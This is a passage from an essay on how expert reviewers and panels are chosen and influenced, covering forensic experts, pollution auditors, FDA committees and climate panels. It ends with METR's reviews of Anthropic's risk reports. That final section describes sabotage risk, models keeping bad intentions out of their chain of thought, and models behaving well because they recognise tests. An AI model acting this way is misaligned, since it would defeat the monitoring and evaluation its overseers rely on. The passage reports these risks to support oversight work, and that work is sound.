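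Because the experiment assigned experts to sides at random, selection cannot explain the result. Some kind of influence affected their judgments, even though they were trained professionals using standard instruments. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of money, since both groups were paid. The groups differed in which side they believed they were working for and which side's lawyer they had contact with. Loyalty to their side may have mattered as much as the hope of future fees.

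The two groups' scores diverged, but the experiment also had no group working for a neutral client such as the court, so it is unclear whether one side's experts or both departed from the scores they would otherwise have given. Not every expert showed the bias, but each worked alone, so the study did not directly test whether a panel would have corrected it.

Influence and selection can also operate together. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty and asked whose cases they would accept. Of 206 who answered, 140 would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse all death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen opposed the death penalty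 more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone.

Some experts therefore select themselves by attitude, though most in this survey did not. Neal measured only what experts said they would do, and the 206 were about a fifth of those she sent the questionnaire to. She did not measure how lawyers choose experts, which could add much more selection. A company can use an expert's published papers to judge that expert's likely verdict before hiring, whereas Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to their pretend clients at random. Their experiment may therefore understate the gap between opposing experts in real disputes.

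### Later experiments and attempts to reduce the bias

Later experiments have given less consistent results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's statement about sexual abuse was credible. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that the court, the defence or the alleged victim's lawyer had hired them. The groups' verdicts did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did.

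Finding no difference in verdicts is weak evidence that none existed. More than half of the participants were students, the reward was a voucher worth a few euros, and the researchers recruited fewer people than planned. The sample was too small to reliably detect an effect below medium size. The shift in emphasis may still matter, because a commissioned review usually reaches its client as a long text, and its choice of evidence shapes what later readers conclude.

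Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments on similar cases, in which participants received letters arguing the hiring side's position. The letters biased participants in the experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, but not in those by Arbiyah and colleagues. In another experiment, with experts in witness suggestibility, McAuliff and Arter found bias towards the hiring side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Evidence on a contested hazard is usually ambiguous, so its reviewers may be more open to this bias than the average expert witness.

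If experts favour their clients without noticing, teaching them to reason differently might help. Sauerland and colleagues told participants to consider information on both sides and, in a further experiment, gave them alternative accounts of what had happened. Neither approach reduced the bias. Otzipka and Volbert tried a more elaborate method devised by an American intelligence analyst. The assessor draws a grid with competing explanations along the top and evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Half of the participants used the grid, and it made no significant difference to their verdicts or choice of evidence. German courts already require experts to consider alternative explanations, so the grid might have had more effect in a country with looser rules.

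Medical journals have relied on disclosure and exclusion instead. According to Nejstgaard and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* bars authors with major financial conflicts (above $10,000) from writing narrative reviews and editorials. This rule protects the journal's readers, but a company can still hire the same authors and publish elsewhere. The company still chooses the reviewer, who still has a reason to please it.

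### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changed who chose pollution auditors and who paid them. The state requires certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution regulator. Ordinarily the plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee, much as a manufacturer does when it commissions a safety review. An auditor who reports a violation therefore risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

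Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit.
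- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been closer to the repeat measurements.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied. Auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, which would not happen with honest measurements.

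Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave a similar result. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This supports the influence that Murrie and colleagues found.

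The researchers also took their own pollution measurements at both groups of plants after the audits. Plants under the new system emitted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports. The Gujarat experiment therefore showed that more accurate verdicts reduced pollution, whereas surveys of published reviews can show only that verdicts differ.

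The experiment gives strong evidence about the package as a whole, because plants were assigned to it at random. It does not show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, a centrally paid fee and the possibility of a repeat measurement, and no group had only one of these. Auditors may have become honest because clients could not dismiss them. They may instead have feared that the technicians would catch them, in which case plants could have gone on choosing and paying their own auditors. The fixed fee may also have let auditors afford measurements that they had previously skipped or invented.

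The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from that of the other changes, because the bonus began only in the second year. Comparing the two years hints at its effect but isn't a clean test, since by then the auditors had a year's experience of the other changes and knew that the repeat measurements really took place. Measuring each change separately would require some plants with only random assignment, some with only central payment and some with only repeat measurements. That would mean using many more plants or accepting much less certainty about each change.

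This uncertainty limits what other fields can copy. The experiment does not show that paying into a neutral fund works when the company still chooses its reviewer. Repeat measurements are also easier for a chimney than for most contested hazards. Technicians could visit a plant soon after the auditor and compare their reading with the report, but nobody could check Doll's judgment on whether vinyl chloride caused brain cancer this way. Someone could rerun a test on an AI model, whoever paid the first evaluator, if the developer gave them access.

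## How panels are chosen and how their members vote

The forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them each worked alone. Whether a panel would have done better depends on how similar its members' mistakes are, and therefore on who picks the members and how they reach a verdict.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

Suppose five experts vote on whether a chemical causes cancer. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and one expert's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

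- All five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵).
- Exactly four are right 36.0% of the time (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3).
- Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²).

If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. With 17 members, the size of IARC's glyphosate panel, the figure is about 96%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

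Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct yes-or-no answer, that members vote for what they believe, and that each member is right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the standard studies mislead most people who read them, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than any single member.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Experts on a hazard have usually read the same studies and often trained in the same departments, so their errors are correlated. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. That number is n when the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and falls to one when they are perfectly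 correlated (r = 1).

For 17 members with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 17 / 5.8, or about three independent members. Adding more people of the same kind barely helps, since 100 of them would be equivalent to 3.3 independent members, and no number would be equivalent to more than 3.33. The formula is for averages of estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. But if 17 voters were equivalent to three independent ones, the majority would be right 78% of the time instead of 96%. The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true figure for a hazard panel is hard to measure because the right answer is seldom known.

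Ten members whose errors correlate at 0.1 are together about as reliable as five independent ones, and more reliable than the 17. Someone choosing a panel should therefore care more about varied training, data and interests than about the number of members.

Larger panels have another drawback. A member's vote changes the result only if the others split evenly, which in the example happens 26% of the time on a panel of five and 5% on a panel of 17. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, a theoretical paper, considers members who want the panel to be right but also want to have voted the right way themselves. When their vote is less likely to change the result, they can use it more freely to protect their own record.

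### One screener or two

A randomised trial measured what a second judge adds to one small part of a review. Before assessing the evidence, reviewers read hundreds or thousands of abstracts (the short summaries at the top of papers) and discard the irrelevant ones. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020) reports on 280 people who screened abstracts online after a training exercise. They made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers checked those decisions against two published reviews.

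A single screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and a pair missed 2.5%. This is close to the 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%) that a pair would miss if their errors were independent.

Adding a second screener also let more irrelevant abstracts through. Single screeners wrongly kept 21% of them, and pairs kept 31%, apparently because an abstract stayed in if either person wanted it. If the errors had been independent, pairs would have kept 37%, so the two screeners often wrongly kept the same abstracts. In a literature search these mistakes do little harm, because somebody will read the full paper and exclude it. A verdict that a substance is dangerous gets no such later check, and a second person may help less when two people must agree on a verdict than when they are compiling a list. The trial shows how much one careful person can overlook, though it tested neither experts nor judgements about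 hazards.

### Drug advisers with ties to companies

The best evidence on how real panels vote comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts. The FDA often decides on a new drug alone but consults a committee when the decision is difficult. Members receive briefing papers from the FDA and the company, then question both, discuss the drug and vote at a meeting that usually lasts a day. The votes are not binding, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, an analysis of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the FDA followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones.

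Many members of FDA panels have had financial ties to drug companies. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest at 73% of them. The FDA excluded members from meetings only 22 times.

Lurie and colleagues were able to study votes on specific drugs at 76 meetings. Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). The effect came from members with ties to competitors, who were 20% more likely to favour the drug. Members with ties to the company that made the drug appeared less likely to favour it, but that estimate rested on 11 meetings and had a very wide interval. One explanation, which would involve selection rather than influence, is that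 people who work with drug companies tend to think well of drugs in general.

Removing every member with a tie would not have reversed the result of any of these votes. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. This difference is weak evidence of bias because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin.

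Votes on other panels have been closer. In 2005 an FDA panel considered three painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues note that without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. A later panel reconsidered three cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, one of its six verdicts would have changed without the members whom the FDA had excused from its conflict rules. A small bias can therefore decide a close vote, though most votes are not close.

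*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with financial ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The last column below converts the paper's odds ratios into percentages, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote for a drug.

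| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Would vote for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| The maker only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the maker only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with bias and non-exclusive ties are not. The figures support the first claim better than the second, since the gap between 1.16 and 1.49 could easily be due to chance. The result for advisory boards is much more striking. Someone who advises only one company on its products may think much like an employee, whatever the fee.

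Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. They found stronger evidence that votes depend on members' characteristics, such as their expertise. None of these studies assigned ties at random, so none can separate influence from selection. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary ties shift votes slightly and that close, exclusive ones may shift them a lot.

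### FDA's waivers

US law generally bars advisers from meetings that could affect their finances. The FDA can waive the ban if its need for the person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict of interest, or if the financial interest is too small to matter. It must publish details of the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012.

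GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted how often FDA excluded committee members over conflicts of interest and how often it granted waivers that let them take part anyway. Between June 2018 and May 2025, members of the two committees that review opioids received 496 invitations. FDA excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver, to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The cancer drugs committee had 57 exclusions and 24 waivers from 673 invitations over nearly the same period. Cancer drug specialists probably work with companies more often, which makes them harder to replace.

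FDA relies on what members declare and does not check other sources. Outsiders can see which waivers it grants, but not its decisions to admit members who have no disqualifying financial interest but might appear partial. Officials told GAO that FDA made 123 of these decisions between 2018 and 2024. In 2019 FDA withdrew its guidance on how it decides who has a conflict, so outsiders cannot see the reasoning it applies to members without waivers. A 2012 law requires such guidance, but FDA had not published a replacement by March 2026. Its parent department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a timetable for publishing one.

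The committees also include patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest, though some belong to groups that drug companies fund.

### Voting in turn and voting together

Until the summer of 2007, the FDA's advisers voted one at a time. The chair called on each member in turn to announce a vote and explain it. A member who doubted a drug might hear four respected colleagues vote for it, conclude that they knew something he or she didn't, and vote yes too. Economists call this herding. The record would then show five votes in favour, though only four reflected independent opinions.

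On 1 August 2007, the FDA switched all its committees to simultaneous voting, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Members now press buttons at the same time and don't reveal or explain their votes until after the count.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, built a statistical model of how members weigh their own view against the votes they have heard. They estimated that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Most never faced that choice, and about 9% of votes cast in turn were actual herd votes. Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, herded more than regular members. Nobody observes a member's private opinion, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions.

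*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote before the change and 26% after. Adjusting for differences in the drugs, questions and members reduced the fall to 32%. This suggests that some of the earlier agreement was only apparent, which matters because FDA almost always follows unanimous advice.

The study attributes about half of the fall in unanimity to better discussion rather than to the end of herding. When members must vote without first hearing one another's votes, they have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. The transcripts fit this account. Discussion covered more topics, as measured by how widely the words spread in meaning, and speaking time became more equal. The share of questions that members addressed to one another rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Herding could still explain much of the rest,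 because the estimate of the voting rule's remaining effect was too imprecise to rule out either zero or a substantial effect.

The panels' advice may also have improved. The study followed 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and FDA had approved:

| Later outcome | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
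| Approved without a boxed warning, then given one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Boxed warning made stronger | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

A boxed warning is FDA's most serious safety label. Drugs approved later have had less time for problems to emerge, and after the researchers adjusted for that, only the fall in boxed warnings added after approval was statistically significant. FDA also put boxed warnings on more of the drugs at approval, 53% in the later period compared with 39% in the earlier one. This could explain the fall, because fewer risky drugs were left without a warning. Committees may have spotted the risks sooner, or FDA may have become more cautious.

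The before-and-after design is also a weakness, because no committee kept the old system for comparison and Congress capped conflict waivers in the same year. The main findings on unanimity and discussion held up when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change and compared meetings under the same chair. There is good evidence that simultaneous voting makes panels less uniform, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them more accurate.

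Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of FDA's panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. The study covered only split votes, so this result does not rule out herding, although it looks like the opposite. If early speakers had persuaded everyone, the vote would have been unanimous and the study would have excluded it.

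### Two panels on greenhouse gases

Voting rules matter little if the person who picks the panel already knows how the members will vote. A 2025 dispute over greenhouse gases shows how much can depend on the choice of members.

In 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In 2025, EPA proposed to rescind it, drawing on *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a report for the US Energy Department. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the report's five authors, who called themselves the Climate Working Group: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The National Academies, a private body that Congress chartered to advise on science, responded with its own study.

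| | Energy Department's group | National Academies' panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The Energy Secretary | The Academies, which also paid for the study |
| Members | Five, all known as sceptics of mainstream climate science | Specialists in several fields, under a former president of Princeton University |
| Evidence | Published research, especially on points the authors thought other assessments played down | Published research, especially since 2009 |
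| Review before release | Energy Department and national laboratory staff | Outside experts |
| Main conclusion | Warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good | The 2009 finding was accurate, and the evidence of harm is now beyond scientific dispute |

Both groups could read the same public literature, so they disagreed mostly because of who their members were and what they set out to do.

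The five authors answered the charge of one-sidedness by saying they had agreed to write only if the department did not edit them, a condition Richard Doll had also demanded for his review of vinyl chloride. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and said openly that they had concentrated on serious research that recent assessments had left out or played down. On this view, the mainstream assessments are the unbalanced ones, and a report that corrects them need not repeat their arguments.

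Environmental Defense Fund (2025), an advocacy organization, complained to a federal court that the group did not have "a single member" who agreed with the scientific consensus, and that the government had kept the group secret for months. More than 85 climate scientists submitted a rebuttal of over 400 pages, which accused the group of misrepresenting research and picking convenient data. Some researchers cited in the report said the group had misread their papers.

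A report that collects neglected objections can be useful to readers who also have the mainstream assessment, but it is a poor guide by itself because the choice of topics largely determines the conclusion. Leaving the report unedited does little to make it more reliable, since a minister who picks five people for their known views has no need to edit what they write. Having five members also adds little if they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the five together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges.

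Some of the same doubts apply to the Academies' panel. Its members relied on much the same data and models as earlier assessments, so its agreement with them is weaker support than it looks. The panel also began work after EPA had announced its proposal, knowing that the result would bear on it. The Republican chairman of the House oversight committee opened an investigation into whether the study was partisan. However, the Academies sent the draft to outside reviewers, who could catch errors before publication, while the Energy Department's group received most of its outside criticism only after EPA had used its work.

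### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to keep secret or biased outside influence out of federal decisions, as The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda* explains. Under the Act, an agency that sets up a committee of outside advisers must generally announce it, open its meetings and records to the public, and balance the points of view among its members.

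The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. The government disbanded the working group in early September but argued that the Act had never applied to it, because its members had met only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). The court found that the group had given the department policy advice and recommendations (quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*).

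Young entered judgment on 30 January 2026, according to the latest entry in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He declared that the Act had covered the group. He also found that the government had made up for its secrecy by releasing the records, though the plaintiffs got them only after the report had already been used. He dismissed EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it. The plaintiffs called the judgment a clear victory and demanded that EPA drop its proposal. But the judgment is about how the department set up and ran the group, and it does not settle whether the group was right about the climate.

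An agency can also avoid the Act by calling a panel something else. In 2025 FDA held five meetings of what it calls "expert panels", which discuss evidence and recommend action. FDA officials told GAO that these panels differ from advisory committees and are not subject to the Act.

A separate part of the Act, which Congress added in 1997, covers studies that agencies commission from the National Academies. The Academies must try to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. They must also publish the members' names and biographies, let the public comment on them, and aim for a balanced membership. The public can attend sessions where a panel gathers information but not those where it deliberates.

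The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a bias. Owning shares in an affected company is a conflict and normally rules a person out. Having publicly argued for one side is a bias, which the Academies try to offset by appointing people with other views. The distinction is sensible, since excluding everyone with an opinion would exclude the experts. But it leaves much to the judgement of whoever appoints the panel, because no rule sets how many dissenters a balanced panel needs when most specialists agree.

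### Dissent in consensus reports

Many panels, including IARC's, try to agree on a single text. Critics object that consensus hides how divided the members were. The margin of a vote affects how likely the panel is to be right. Suppose a chemical is as likely as not to cause cancer, and independent members who are each right 70% of the time vote on whether it does. If they vote 5–0 that it does, the probability that they are right is almost 99%. If they vote 3–2, it is only 70%, the same as if one member had been asked. A 9–8 vote on a panel of 17 also gives 70%, because each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other. A reader who is told only the panel's conclusion cannot distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

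Members drafting a joint text can also end up with sentences vague enough for everyone to sign. They may concede a point because they are tired or outranked, as the FDA's advisers sometimes followed earlier voters.

Minority statements are the simplest way to keep a joint report from hiding disagreement. In footnotes to the Lewis panel's report on reactor safety, Frank von Hippel recorded a doubt that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reflected in its policy. A purely joint report would have omitted it. An interested party may quote one dissenter as though the panel had split evenly, so a minority statement should include the number of members who support it.

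In its guidance on voting, FDA rejects secret ballots so that people can connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, trace the preference for public votes partly to suspicion that experts collude with drug companies. Pham-Kanter and the others could test that suspicion only because FDA publishes how each member voted.

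Some officials would rather not hold votes on individual drugs. Robert Califf, when he ran FDA, called such a vote the "gladiator vote" and preferred meetings on general questions, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. In a survey reported in the same article, 95% of respondents wanted a vote on whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. Lurie, testifying for the consumer group CSPI (2024), also urged FDA to keep voting. Califf was right that a yes or no conveys little of what members think, but FDA already asks them to explain their votes. Without a vote, there would be no count to show how divided they are.

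Open meetings let outsiders check that a report matches the discussion behind it. Companies can also use them to make their case, and Lurie and colleagues found 47 instances in which a drug's sponsor had flown in a member of the public to speak. An audience may make members guarded, because experts dislike looking ignorant in public, but it does not have to prevent frank discussion. FDA's meetings stayed public after 2007, yet its advisers became more willing to question one another, a change that could be measured only from the transcripts.

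## METR's reviews of AI developers' risk reports

The FDA's advisers question drug companies in public and anyone can read the transcripts, but outside scrutiny of AI developers mostly takes place in private, on terms the developer and the reviewer negotiate. Some of the best-documented examples involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its risk reports, Anthropic sets out its own case about the dangers its models pose. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to the list in METR's *Updates*.

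### Reviewing a case and building one

When METR reviews a risk report, it checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument. An independent assessment goes further, because METR gathers evidence itself and makes its own case for how large the risk is. Terms vary across the industry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an "evaluation" as a single test and an "assessment" as a broader judgement on whether evidence supports a claim. By that definition, METR's reviews are also assessments.

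A reviewer can accept or fault a developer's case without showing whether the model is safe, because the developer chose which dangers to discuss and may have left out reasons that support its conclusion. The Lewis panel on reactor safety likewise reviewed somebody else's case and offered no estimate of its own.

### The pilot review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden flaw in software or distorting research on AI safety. Anthropic released the report in October 2025 with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

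METR described the procedure in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and its planned redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its verdict would depend, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that Anthropic had shared everything essential it knew. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

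To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview does little to verify a company's honesty.

METR uncovered a mistake by asking questions. Claude models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and staff can search it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to keep them but leave them out of its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of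 its report. A reviewer who had only read the draft would probably have missed this. METR could not verify some of Anthropic's other answers, including its estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models.

METR also considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced secrecy and openness reasonably, and whether any redacted text affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. At METR's request, Anthropic added a general description of some redacted information about differences between models.

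METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything revealing. It considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

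An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had revised its report to fix many of the problems METR raised. The public therefore got a better report but saw less of what had been wrong with it. METR later started publishing two reviews side by side, one of the report as first submitted and one that took revisions into account.

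### The reports on Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* raised two major objections. The first was that the model might behave well in tests because it could tell they were tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

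METR dropped or softened some of its other objections after Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions. One answer concerned an experiment that tested whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious task during normal work. Anthropic said that the experiment had flaws and that the model had probably performed worse than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR marked the objections it had changed because of Anthropic's answers, but readers could not see all the information behind those changes.

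The employee survey became the main issue in METR's next review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on automated research and development, where the fear is that AI systems could take over the research that improves AI, and that dangerous abilities would then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such research, and that the risk of catastrophe was therefore very low. Models already scored too high on most of its tests for the results to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

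The crucial survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.
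- The wording hinted at the expected answer. Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to rule a capability threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not the others, to clarify what they meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.
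- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR also found gaps in the argument. AI could greatly speed up progress without automating everything, for instance by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

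METR wrote of Anthropic's report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Months of public use are better evidence that the model can't do a researcher's job than a short accident-free record is that a reactor is safe, because some of the model's many users would probably have noticed if it could. But this evidence came only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it.

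METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the fifth person's answer and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements. It dropped those two objections from the second version of its review and kept the rest. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey better evidence.

### The August 2026 report and METR's own assessment

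Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

METR reviewed the two sections separately and with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". That kind of review can catch weak reasoning but is less likely to catch a factual error like the one about training pressure in 2025, which came to light only because METR could ask follow-up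 questions.

To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy.

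METR drew these data from its own 11-week investigation, which it published the same day under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, rather than assess whether Anthropic's argument was sound. Since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

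METR also polled and interviewed employees. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had distrusted this kind of self-report in May, but it could now compare the answers with benchmark scores and other measures. Productivity at a task differs from progress in AI, so 12 could be right for the first and 1.9 for the second, but the gap shows how misleading the polls would have been as the only evidence.

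The result supports one of METR's objections from May. According to The Indian Express, people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, yet progress had roughly doubled in speed. A case that ruled out only full automation would not have covered this speedup. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

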